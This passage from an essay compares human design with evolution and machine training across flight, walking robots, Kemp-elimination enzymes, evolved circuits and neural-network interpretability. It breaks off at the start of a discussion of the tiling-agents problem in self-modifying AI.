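An Alibaba Cloud table with the same Gemini and GPT-5.2 scores gives two results for Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-397B, 52.3 and 43.3, so the setup can change a single model's score by nine points.

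Python probably accounts for a good part of the improvement. A program can enlarge a corner of the picture, compare two figures pixel by pixel, or fill the corridors of a maze with colour until it reaches the exit. Kimi reported results with and without Python on ZeroBench, another set of very hard visual questions. With Python, Claude Fable 5 rose from 23% to 46%, and the other four models in the table gained between 17 and 19 points. On MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions about pictures, Python added only 2 to 5 points. If Python helped about as much on BabyVision as on ZeroBench, the July models would still have clearly outperformed the January ones without it, but would have remained well behind adults. Moonshot was also reporting on its own model and its competitors', and the BabyVision questions had been public since January, so later models may have trained on similar puzzles.

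By the performance standard, the best models with tools came within four points of educated adults on questions that most models had failed badly half a year earlier. The July results can't be compared with children's scores, because the children answered only the shorter set. High scores on these puzzles also don't carry over to every visual task. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised professional charts in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September 2026, scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. Many adults would do worse, since the charts include survival curves and engineering plots that people need training to read.

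Trained networks fall furthest short of the explanation standard. Yuille and Liu reported that some units inside them respond to recognisable things, such as the wheel of a car, but considered such findings impressionistic. Researchers have since understood a few units, including some that detect curves, well enough to rewrite them by hand. A model that solves a maze by writing a program produces code that a person can read and that may be as easy to explain as SIFT. But the model first has to recognise the picture as a maze and find its entrance, and it does this with learned weights.

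## Flight, walking and enzymes as further tests

Object recognition may be unusually hard to design, because a program has to know so much about what the world contains. Flight should suit design from principles, because air follows the same few equations around every wing. Moravec used it as an encouraging precedent. Walking machines have to cope with ground their builders have never seen. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, depend on the exact positions of thousands of atoms. For both walking and enzymes, people have tried writing solutions by hand and finding them by search.

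### What the Wright brothers took from birds

The Wright brothers got their method of control partly from watching birds. According to *An Inkling of an Idea*, ornithologists disagreed at the time about whether birds steer by shifting their weight or by moving their wings. Wilbur Wright saw a pigeon manoeuvre too quickly for a shift of weight to explain it. In 1900 he wrote to the glider builder Octave Chanute that he believed a buzzard tipped over by a gust regains its balance by twisting its wing tips (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). If the rear edge of the right tip turns up and the rear edge of the left tip turns down, the right wing loses lift and the left wing gains it, so the bird rolls to the right. The brothers built a biplane whose wings the pilot could twist with wires.

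The Wright brothers could not learn from birds how much lift a wing of a particular size and curve would produce, so they relied on published tables. In December 1900 Wright reported that loading their first glider increased the pull of the wind more than they had expected from the tables. He blamed the unvarnished cloth and the flatness of the wings. After more disappointing flights in 1901, the brothers decided that the tables were wrong. They built a wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of well over a hundred small model wings. In a letter in the collection of the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Orville credited this "laboratory work" with making their powered machine possible.

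Testing so many wings was a kind of search, but the brothers also used the measurements to calculate how wings they had not built would behave. They designed their propellers, which no bird has, by treating each blade as a wing moving in a circle. They therefore used reverse engineering for control, and design from measured principles for lift and thrust.

### Aircraft compared with birds and insects

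Aircraft are much faster than animals. A Boeing 747 cruises at about 900 km/h, while swifts reach about 110 km/h in level flight and peregrine falcons just over 300 km/h in a dive. A 747 also carries hundreds of people, but some birds can carry a similar load relative to their weight. Fuel and cargo can make up about half of a 747's weight at take-off, and fat can make up about half the weight of a bar-tailed godwit setting off across the Pacific.

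Energy use is harder to compare. In *Planes II*, the physicist David MacKay asked whether physics requires a certain amount of energy for each ton and kilometre flown, whether the flyer is a 747 or a tern. In steady level flight, lift $L$ equals the weight $mg$, and the energy needed to cover a distance $d$ is the drag $D$ times $d$, divided by the efficiency $\eta$ with which the flyer turns fuel into useful work. So

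$$\frac{m d}{E} = \frac{\eta}{g}\cdot\frac{L}{D}.$$

The left side is the number of kilograms that one joule carries one metre. Size doesn't appear on the right, so a bird and an airliner should get the same result if their wings are equally good and the bird's muscles are as efficient as the airliner's engines. An airliner with 17 times as much lift as drag and engines that are 35% efficient gets about 0.61 kg·m/J.

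Wilbur Wright thought he was near the limit as early as 1905. He wrote to Chanute that one horsepower could carry about 75 pounds at 30 miles per hour (0.61 kg·m/J) or 35 pounds at 75 miles per hour (0.71 kg·m/J). These figures count the engine's output, not the energy in the fuel. He added that the brothers would revise their views if they saw proof that birds did very much better.

AI Impacts, a research project that studies how AI might develop, later collected figures for two animals and ten machines. The table shows some of the results in AI Impacts (2020):

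| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Gossamer Albatross (human-powered) | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar drone) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

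The last column mostly reflects size. A butterfly that weighs about half a gram needs very little energy to go a long way, but a 747 uses less energy per kilogram to cover the same distance. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared mass times distance per unit of energy and found the albatross 2 to 8 times as efficient as the best machine, the 747. In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr and concluded that human designs were ahead by two orders of magnitude.

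That conclusion depends on a questionable calculation. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the length of a 56,000 km flight by the energy in a single battery charge. But the drone flew for about 1,500 hours, according to a source in the paper's footnotes, and the sun recharged its battery every day. Counting one full charge for each of about 62 nights reduces the figure to 1.8 kg·m/J, within the albatross's range. Including the sunlight that powered the motors by day would reduce it further.

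The albatross's figure omits the energy it gets from the wind. If its muscles turn a quarter of its food energy into work, then by the formula even 1.4 kg·m/J would require 55 times as much lift as drag, whereas real albatrosses achieve about 20. So both record holders got much of their energy free. Neither side has a clear lead in efficiency, and AI Impacts called its results weak evidence in any case, because the sample is small and these flyers weren't optimised purely for either measure.

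People also built airliners without understanding how every animal flies. *Advancing flight physics through natural adaptation and animal learning* (2024) credits Charles Ellington and colleagues with revealing in 1996 how insects get much of their lift. By then people had been flying aeroplanes for more than ninety years. In insect flight, a vortex along the front edge of the flapping wing lowers the pressure above it.

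### Walking by planning and by training

A common way to write a walking controller by hand is model-predictive control. The robot's computer contains a model of the robot, sometimes just a single rigid block that the feet push against. Many times a second, the program predicts how the body would move over the next moment under different sequences of forces. It chooses the sequence that best meets the goals its designers set, carries out only the first part, measures what happened and plans again.

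Suppose somebody shoves a robot of mass $m$, so that it drifts sideways at speed $v$. A planner that looks only one step of length $\Delta t$ ahead might choose the sideways force $f$ that minimises

$$\left(v + \frac{f\,\Delta t}{m}\right)^2 + r f^2.$$

The first term penalises the remaining drift, and the second penalises effort. For a 10 kg robot drifting at 0.5 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds and $r = 0.0001$, the best force is 25 newtons against the drift. This halves the speed, and the next plan halves it again. The planner also keeps the force within the limit set by friction. The robot presses on the floor with 98 newtons, so on concrete (friction coefficient 0.6) its feet can push sideways with up to 59 newtons. On ice (coefficient 0.1), the limit is 9.8 newtons, and one step reduces the drift only to 0.4 m/s. The builder can predict the effect of changing the robot's weight or the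 floor, so the controller meets the explanation standard.

Controllers of this kind can handle difficult machines. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) reports that a standard planning algorithm, using a free physics simulator as its model, could make a four-legged robot walk on two legs and control a full-sized humanoid in real time. The planner guesses a sequence of actions, simulates the resulting motion, and uses equations simplified around that motion to improve the sequence. But *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) notes that people have to design the gait, the pattern in which the feet touch the ground, for model-based controllers, and that methods combining planning with cameras depend heavily on knowing exactly where the robot is.

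Reinforcement learning replaces the planner with a trained network, usually called a policy. *CTBC* (2025) traces its use in legged robots to work by Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues in 2019. Their policy takes in a desired velocity and sensor readings, and outputs a target position for each joint. A simple rule then pulls each joint towards its target like a spring. In simulation, the robot earns reward for moving at the desired velocity and loses it for wasted effort. Because the simulator modelled the motors poorly, Hwangbo and colleagues trained another network to predict how the real motors respond.

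Later policies let a two-legged robot called Cassie climb real stairs without cameras. One team trained a walking policy in 20 minutes, and it worked on a real robot without further training. People still write the rewards and the simulator, but they don't specify where the foot should go when it hits an unexpected step.

Miller, Fahmi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, compared a trained controller with model-based ones on MIT's Mini-Cheetah, a small four-legged robot. The trained controller was less sensitive to errors in the model and in estimates of the robot's state, and it outperformed the model-based controllers in some cases. But it had learned by imitating the movements and joint torques that a model-based controller had calculated. Imitating the torques improved its performance, so it did better partly because of a controller that people had designed.

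By 2025, leading developers relied heavily on training. In March of that year, Boston Dynamics showed its Atlas humanoid running and cartwheeling with policies trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of human movement. Others combined training with model-predictive control. In *Residual MPC* (2025), a trained policy adds corrections to the controller's output.

The 2026 robot half-marathon in Beijing shows how quickly humanoid robots have improved. AP's *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that a humanoid from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of 7 metres per second. Jacob Kiplimo's human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing* (2026). Another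 Honor robot finished sooner than the 2026 winner, in 48:19, but Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* (2026) notes that a person was steering it remotely. The winner, which steered itself, met the performance standard for running on a prepared road, but this is only weak evidence that it could cross rubble or move around a crowded kitchen.

### Enzymes for a reaction that no known organism uses

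In the Kemp elimination, a base pulls a hydrogen nucleus off a small ring-shaped molecule, and the ring opens. Chemists know of no natural enzyme that evolved for this reaction, so designers can't copy one. They can still compare their enzymes with natural enzymes that catalyze other reactions.

Two numbers describe an enzyme's speed. The catalytic rate, $k_{cat}$, is how many molecules one enzyme molecule converts per second when it has as many as it can handle. $K_M$ is the concentration of those molecules at which the enzyme works at half that rate. Dividing $k_{cat}$ by $K_M$ gives the catalytic efficiency, which measures how well the enzyme works when the molecules are scarce.

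Daniela Röthlisberger, David Baker and colleagues designed the first of these enzymes on a computer in 2008. They calculated an ideal arrangement of chemical groups around the reacting molecule, then looked for natural proteins that could hold the groups in place. The designs worked, but poorly, and one converted only about one molecule every 55 seconds. The researchers then put that enzyme through seven rounds of laboratory evolution, in which they mutated its gene at random, tested the resulting enzymes and kept the best. This raised the rate to about 1.4 molecules per second. Rebecca Blomberg, Donald Hilvert and colleagues started with a better design from 2012 and reached about 700 per second after 17 rounds.

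Many designs had failed because of tiny errors. A shift of a few tenths of an ångström (one ten-billionth of a metre) or a few degrees can make an enzyme many times slower. In 2025, Listov, Vos and colleagues, in *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, tried to control the whole protein as well as the active site, where the reaction happens. They generated millions of designs on a computer, filtered them by calculated energy and other properties, and tested 73 in the laboratory. Three showed measurable activity, all of it weak. The team then redesigned the active sites of the best two and tested 18 variants.

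| Enzyme | Rate (per second) | Efficiency (per molar per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer designs from 2008 and 2012 | 0.006–0.7 | 1–420 |
| Des27, first version (2025) | below 1 | 130 |
| Des27.7, redesigned (2025) | 2.85 | 12,700 |
| Des27.7 with one more change (2025) | 30 | 123,000 |
| Median natural enzyme | 10 | 100,000 |
| Best result of the 17 rounds (2013) | about 700 | about 230,000 |

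The best 2025 design therefore performed as well as a typical natural enzyme without any rounds of random mutation, though laboratory evolution had already produced a much faster enzyme. X-ray measurements showed that the active site of Des27.7 closely matched the design.

Designers could work out a new active site, but the fast enzymes still depended on structures that evolution had found. Listov and colleagues cut five natural enzymes from one family into five fragments each and recombined the fragments into 2,500 new backbones. They also used data on related natural proteins to decide which amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, the program could use. The 73 designs matched their closest natural relatives at 41% to 59% of positions. Des27.7 differed from its closest relative by 141 mutations and had a new active site, but it kept the family's overall barrel shape. Recent enzymes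 built into AI-generated proteins were slower, with rates of only 0.03 to 0.7 per second.

The team's explanations were incomplete too. The program had rated all 12 variants of Des27 as promising, yet their efficiencies ranged from 21 to 12,700. The researchers found only after testing them that efficiency closely followed how tightly atoms packed around the catalytic base. The last improvement, which made the enzyme about ten times faster, came from replacing a flat, ring-shaped group in the active site with one that had no ring. Designers had believed for almost two decades that the active site needed such a ring to grip the molecule.

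### Where engineers can expect to do better

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggested that anyone who wants to enhance the human body, for example with drugs that improve memory, should ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody can answer, the enhancement may have a hidden drawback. Good answers are that the trade-offs have changed since the body evolved, that people have aims other than reproduction, or that natural selection could not have produced the enhancement.

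Food is a good example of a changed trade-off. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. Aircraft benefit from a similar change, because people can refine fuel and deliver it to airports. The Wright Flyer flew despite using energy far less efficiently than an albatross. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve people almost as well. A running robot can likewise depend on chargers and mechanics. Changed trade-offs explain little about the Kemp enzymes. Des27.7 stays folded above 85 °C, but so do many natural enzymes from microbes in hot springs.

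The difference between engineers' aims and evolution's matters most for the enzymes, because no known organism benefits from the Kemp elimination. The aims also differ for flight and walking, since an airliner doesn't have to reproduce and a racing robot doesn't have to grow up. But engineers can still copy an evolved solution when their aims differ. An Honor engineer quoted in PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026) said his team had modelled its robot on outstanding human athletes and given it legs about 95 cm long.

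Neither of these reasons requires engineers to be as skilled as evolution. Bostrom and Sandberg compared such improvements to fitting new wheels to an existing car, which is much easier than building a car. The comparison fits the 2025 enzymes well, because their designers rebuilt natural proteins, but not aircraft or walking robots, which people had to build from scratch. Changed trade-offs help explain why a cruder machine could be good enough, but not how people managed to design one.

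Natural selection also can't produce some designs. Organisms build with proteins, in water, using weak chemical forces, so Bostrom and Sandberg thought no organism could grow a titanium skeleton. Evolution probably can't produce jet engines or electric motors for the same reason. But this explanation works only if evolution could not have achieved the same effect by other means. It holds for an airliner's speed of 900 km/h, since no animal's muscles could propel it that fast, but not for the Beijing robot's 25 km/h, since horses gallop faster.

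Selection can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even if a large one would help. Wheels may be an example. The robots in *CTBC* have wheels on their legs, but in an animal a turning wheel would twist its own blood vessels, and a half-formed wheel would be little use. Listov and colleagues could change 15 amino acids in the active site at once, without needing each change to be an improvement on its own. The final improvement required changing just one amino acid, so that freedom did not help them with it. Random mutation could have produced that change in a single step, but designers had ruled it out because they thought they knew what the ring was for.

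## Whether people can understand what selection and training produce

People can reverse engineer a product of evolution or training only if they can find out how it works. They can explain part of such a system, predict how the whole will behave, or rebuild it without being able to do the other two. For example, researchers can use trained networks to predict the visual cortex's responses without explaining them.

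### Circuits that nobody designed

Some of the best evidence for pessimism comes from electronics. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a genetic algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by changing bits in the chip's memory. The algorithm set 1,800 bits, which controlled 100 of the chip's components, called cells. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for a 1 kHz tone and 0 volts for a 10 kHz tone, or the reverse. An engineer would normally time the signal with a clock or a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure intervals roughly 100,000 times as long.

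The search began with 50 random settings. Each was tested on the real chip for five seconds with bursts of both tones, and scored by the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The best of the first 50 produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared. The run took two to three weeks.

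Thompson then set the outputs of as many cells as he could to constant values without harming performance, which left 32 cells that mattered. Some of these had no wired path through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range that had occurred during the search, but made errors when he heated it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. On another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though 100 more generations of search restored perfect performance.

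Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later found that the circuit measures the length of single pulses. The input stays high for 500 microseconds at a time during the slow tone and for 50 during the fast one. While it is high, the circuit settles into a fixed state and shows no detectable activity. The circuit produces the correct output within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. One part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted, and two other parts turn this difference into a steady voltage. The unconnected cells lie next to the route these signals take and affect their timing.

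The researchers explained most of the circuit's parts, but they could not find out how it stores the length of the pulse while it appears inactive. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges. Neither a simulation nor a version they built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. They could still predict something that a five-second test could not have shown, which is that the circuit is very unlikely to start misbehaving after months of use, because every pulse resets it to the same logical state.

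In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a similar search for oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal, using ten transistors and no capacitors. Half of the 20 runs came within 1% of the 25 kHz target. Transistors almost never start oscillating by chance, so the scoring also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start. As a result, some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial.

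Bird and Layzell could explain roughly how this evolved radio worked, though people often cite it as an example of how strange the products of search can be. They had more trouble explaining the successful oscillators. When they replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected did not oscillate. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

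Thompson thought human designers avoid such problems by dividing a system into parts, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at several levels. His search had no such restrictions. Bird and Layzell pointed out that adding them would make evolved circuits easier to understand but rule out some of the unusual solutions that make the method attractive.

### A microprocessor as a test animal

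A system can also seem incomprehensible because people are studying it with the wrong methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers. Because people designed this chip, they could check their results against how it actually works. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and a simulation based on this map was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as an animal's behaviours and studied the simulated chip while it started each one.

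| Method | Finding | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some are necessary for only one game | Each does a simple job that has nothing to do with a particular game |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | Those transistors don't directly control brightness |
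| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator (which holds results) doesn't affect the registers (small stores for numbers) | It does |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

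Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. That leaves up to 385 transistors whose removal stopped only one or two games. Someone who didn't know how processors work might have concluded from this that part of the chip was specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

Computer engineering students learn a very different account. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the units it needs, such as an adder to add the numbers in two registers. The adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. None of the analyses revealed this hierarchy. The simulation predicts everything the chip does, but one could in principle build the simulation by copying the circuit from the photographs, without knowing what an adder is.

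The test was harsh in some ways. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and Jonas and Kording thought removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Neuroscientists can also work from a theory. Those who explained the fly's motion detector had a theory of what it computes, so they could look for the parts it required. But the study shows that failing to find an understandable structure is poor evidence that there isn't one, because the 6502 has such a structure at every level.

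*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) claims that AI interpretability, research that tries to explain what happens inside a learned model, repeats the mistake by mapping correlations in systems whose structure nobody specified. This is partly unfair, because one of the methods the paper criticises, activation patching, tests causes by replacing numbers inside a running network and measuring the effect. But removing a transistor also tests causes, and that method gave some of the most misleading results.

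### Recurring designs in living cells

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, once saw no reason to expect that people could understand the insides of organisms or trained networks. He had heard a biologist describe showing an evolved circuit to an electrical engineer, who refused to analyse it because nobody had designed it to be understandable. Wentworth's *Book Review* explains how Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits helped change his mind.

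Alon analysed a network of 424 nodes from the bacterium *E. coli*, each representing roughly one gene. It has 519 connections, each of which means that the protein from one gene turns another gene, or its own, up or down. If the connections were random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of leading back to the gene it came from, so about 519/424, or 1.2, genes would regulate themselves. In the real network, 40 do. Another common pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which gene X regulates Y, and both regulate Z. A random network would have about 1.7 of these loops, and the real one has 42. If Z needs both X and Y to switch on, the loop can filter out brief bursts of X, which end before enough Y has built up.

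These counts show that the network isn't random, but they don't show that its patterns are useful. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene along with its connections, which could multiply a pattern that does nothing. Explanations of what particular circuits achieve are better evidence of usefulness.

One such circuit lets a cell measure the amount of a chemical outside it, even though the number of receptors that detect the chemical varies by chance. Suppose a cell has $R$ receptors, and the chemical is bound to a fraction $p$ of them. Bound receptors activate signal molecules inside the cell. Let $A$ be the number of active signal molecules and $I$ the number of inactive ones. In the most obvious design, activation happens at a rate of $apRI$, and a separate enzyme deactivates the molecules at a rate of $dA$, where $a$ and $d$ are constants. The two rates balance when

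$$\frac{A}{I} = \frac{apR}{d}.$$

The result depends on $R$. If half of the signal molecules are active and the cell gains 20% more receptors, the ratio of active to inactive molecules, $A/I$, rises from 1 to 1.2, and about 55% of the molecules become active. The cell now registers a stronger signal although nothing outside it has changed.

In the better design, the receptors also do the deactivating. If unbound receptors deactivate signal molecules at a rate of $b(1-p)RA$, the balance becomes

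$$apRI = b(1-p)RA, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{A}{I} = \frac{ap}{b(1-p)}.$$

$R$ cancels out, so a cell with 20% more receptors reaches the same balance, only faster. A receptor that undoes its own work makes the measurement reliable, though it looks wasteful. This explains one part of the bacterium well enough for an engineer to build something that works on the same principle. It doesn't come close to predicting the whole bacterium, which has about 4,500 kinds of protein.

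Wentworth argued that the need to work reliably limits evolution to a few designs, and that people can understand them. He described a computer search for chemical systems that could lay out an embryo's body correctly even if its cells made too much or too little of a signal. The systems that worked fell within a few small regions of the range searched, and all used a similar mechanism. This is good evidence that the task restricts the solutions, but weaker evidence that people will understand the solutions to other tasks, because even a problem's only solution could be very complicated.

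### Writing part of a network by hand

Researchers can test their explanation of a trained network by writing weights by hand. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and his group at OpenAI first used it publicly in 2020 for work that explained neurons through their weights. Many researchers now use the term for any work that looks inside a network.

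Olah's group studied ten neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Each responds most strongly to curves facing a particular direction. Neurons in earlier layers detect edges and short lines, and a curve neuron combines their outputs. For example, a neuron that detects arches should respond more if there is a rising line on the left, a flat one at the top and a falling one on the right. Lines that don't fit the arch should reduce its response.

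Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, turned this account into a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers without using the trained values. They then showed drawn curves to both sets of neurons. Across a range of widths and directions, the hand-written neurons responded much like the trained ones, though they coped less well with colours and textures. The comparison didn't test how accurately InceptionV1 would name photographs with the hand-written neurons in place of the originals, so it doesn't show what percentage of the network's performance they would restore.

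Cammarata and colleagues explained part of a neural network and rebuilt it from their explanation, which is a stricter test than most interpretability work has passed. The group hoped to reverse engineer networks completely. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the series, suggests that this would be possible if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, but acknowledges that some neurons are not meaningful. Other researchers later described the network's activity as a sum of a few patterns, much as Olshausen and Field had described photographs, and found additional curve detectors that cannot be seen by examining one neuron at a time.

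Rebuilding a whole network this way is much harder, even if the network is small. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the roughly 26,000 weights of a network for reading handwritten digits, in one reply and without seeing any of the images. Astra designed a first layer that detected ink in particular regions, strokes and loops, and a second that compared the results with several versions of each digit. The network did well above chance, but worse than a simple program that compares each image with the average image of each digit (82.0% accuracy), and far worse than a trained network of the same shape (96.7%). A general idea of what digits look like was enough to write a working network, but it lacked much of the detail that training on the images provided.

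### How much of a network people can explain

Researchers can test an explanation of how a neural network does a task by disabling every part the explanation leaves out and measuring how much of the performance remains. In 2022 Kevin Wang, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer to 26 attention heads, which find the names, suppress the one that occurs twice and output the other. With the other heads disabled, the model kept 87% of its preference for the correct name.

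*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that, in the image classifier AlexNet, a median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score for a category. But identifying those connections doesn't explain what they do, just as listing the transistors needed for *Donkey Kong* doesn't explain the game.

Success is also less common than these figures suggest. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced its answers, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody can combine such figures into a percentage of a network that people understand, because researchers choose which tasks to study. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that this narrow focus can lead to cherry-picked achievements. It adds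 that finding circuits still takes a lot of manual work and that the results are little used outside research.

To make networks easier to understand from the start, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. Performance on the tasks collapsed when the researchers disabled only the sparse models' circuits, so those circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

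In one task, the model had to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. People can follow this circuit much as they would a short program.

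Sparse transformers need far more computing power than dense ones of the same ability. The method also explains new models built to be readable, whereas the models people use are dense. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them that convert each model's activity into a form the other can use. This could eventually help people explain dense models, but only as far as the sparse model works in the same way.

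*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers one at a time, but can't do so in dense models. The fraction would be higher if it included weights of zero, which need no explanation. Even if people could explain every weight separately, they would still face the problem that Jonas and Kording met, in which someone could know what each transistor in a chip does without knowing that the chip contains an adder.

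Being able to repair a system does not prove understanding of it either. Jonas and Kording mention the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's proposal that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. *Mixed Signals* (2026) suggests that this standard is too low. AI models repaired faults that researchers had planted in networks for analysing brain and heart recordings, and filled an empty network with weights that worked on new subjects. But none of the models could tell what a trained network was for when given one. The best score was 0.33, compared with 0.29 for the same model on untrained networks. One model usually recognised the dataset from the layout of the electrodes and named the best-known task for it.

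Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete explanations. In a 2025 essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called mechanistic interpretability a misguided quest. Later that year, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks fully and towards problems where partial understanding is already useful. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious aim.

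A complete explanation would be valuable because, as with Flint's trained sorter, an unexplained part could hide a rare failure. But if Lillicrap and Kording are right, there may be no complete explanation short enough for a person to follow. Thompson and Layzell's work suggests that some questions can be answered without one. They never found out how their circuit stored the length of a pulse, but they understood enough of the circuit to show that it was unlikely to go wrong over time.

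### Whether the modules are really there

People understand a system more easily when it is made of separate parts with separate jobs, so they may tend to see such modules everywhere. The computer analysis of the 6502 sorted identical transistors into types, although some of these types matched real roles, such as storing a bit. Alon's textbook concentrates on circuits that biologists have explained. Several use integral feedback, a method of keeping a quantity steady that engineers already knew. This could mean that evolution and engineers found the same good solution, or that biologists recognise familiar solutions more easily than unfamiliar ones.

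Trained networks pose the same problem. People traced by hand a four-unit circuit that InceptionV1 uses to recognise cars. An automated method later found all four units, along with other car-detecting neurons that people had missed. The circuits in sparse transformers are compact partly because people forced most of the weights to zero.

Still, training can produce modules that nobody designed. Parts of InceptionV1 split into parallel branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. People designed these branches, but training determined which features formed in each. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of research on the branches, reports that all 30 curve-related features in one layer were in the same one of its four branches. The researchers suspected a feedback loop in which features that are useful to one another increasingly collect in the same branch.

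Changing a system is a better test of its modules than looking at it. If the receptor circuit works as Alon says, giving a cell more receptors should leave the final signal unchanged. In the sparse transformers, disabling a small circuit stops the model from doing the task. In Thompson's circuit, holding a cell's output constant could disrupt the circuit's output even when no wire led there from that cell, so dividing the circuit into modules by its wiring would have given the wrong modules.

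The difference may come from the conditions each system had to work in. A cell's circuits have to cope with constant random variation in the numbers of their molecules, while Thompson's circuit had to work only on one part of one chip, near room temperature. Bird and Layzell noted that organisms in stable surroundings can also become narrowly specialised. Thompson planned to test future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, to make them more reliable. If Wentworth is right about reliability, circuits that pass this test should also be easier to understand.

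## What has been proved and tried in self-modification

Wider testing might be enough to make Thompson's circuits reliable, but Yudkowsky wanted a self-modifying mind to prove that each rewrite was safe before making it. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff tried to state this requirement mathematically, but the most straightforward version ruled out most of the rewrites worth making.

### The tiling problem

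Yudkowsky's announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes agents that approve the construction of agents very much like themselves, with similar goals. If each agent approves the next, the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The same mathematics covers an agent that rewrites itself, since this amounts to building a successor and handing control to it.

Suppose a household robot's goal is that no vase ever breaks. It reasons in a proof system $T$, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and takes an action only if it can prove in $T$ that the action is safe for the vases. It is considering building a second robot that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system but thinks faster. The first robot can't work out in advance everything the second one will do, and if it could, it would have little reason to build it. So it has to prove something general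 about the second robot's choices.

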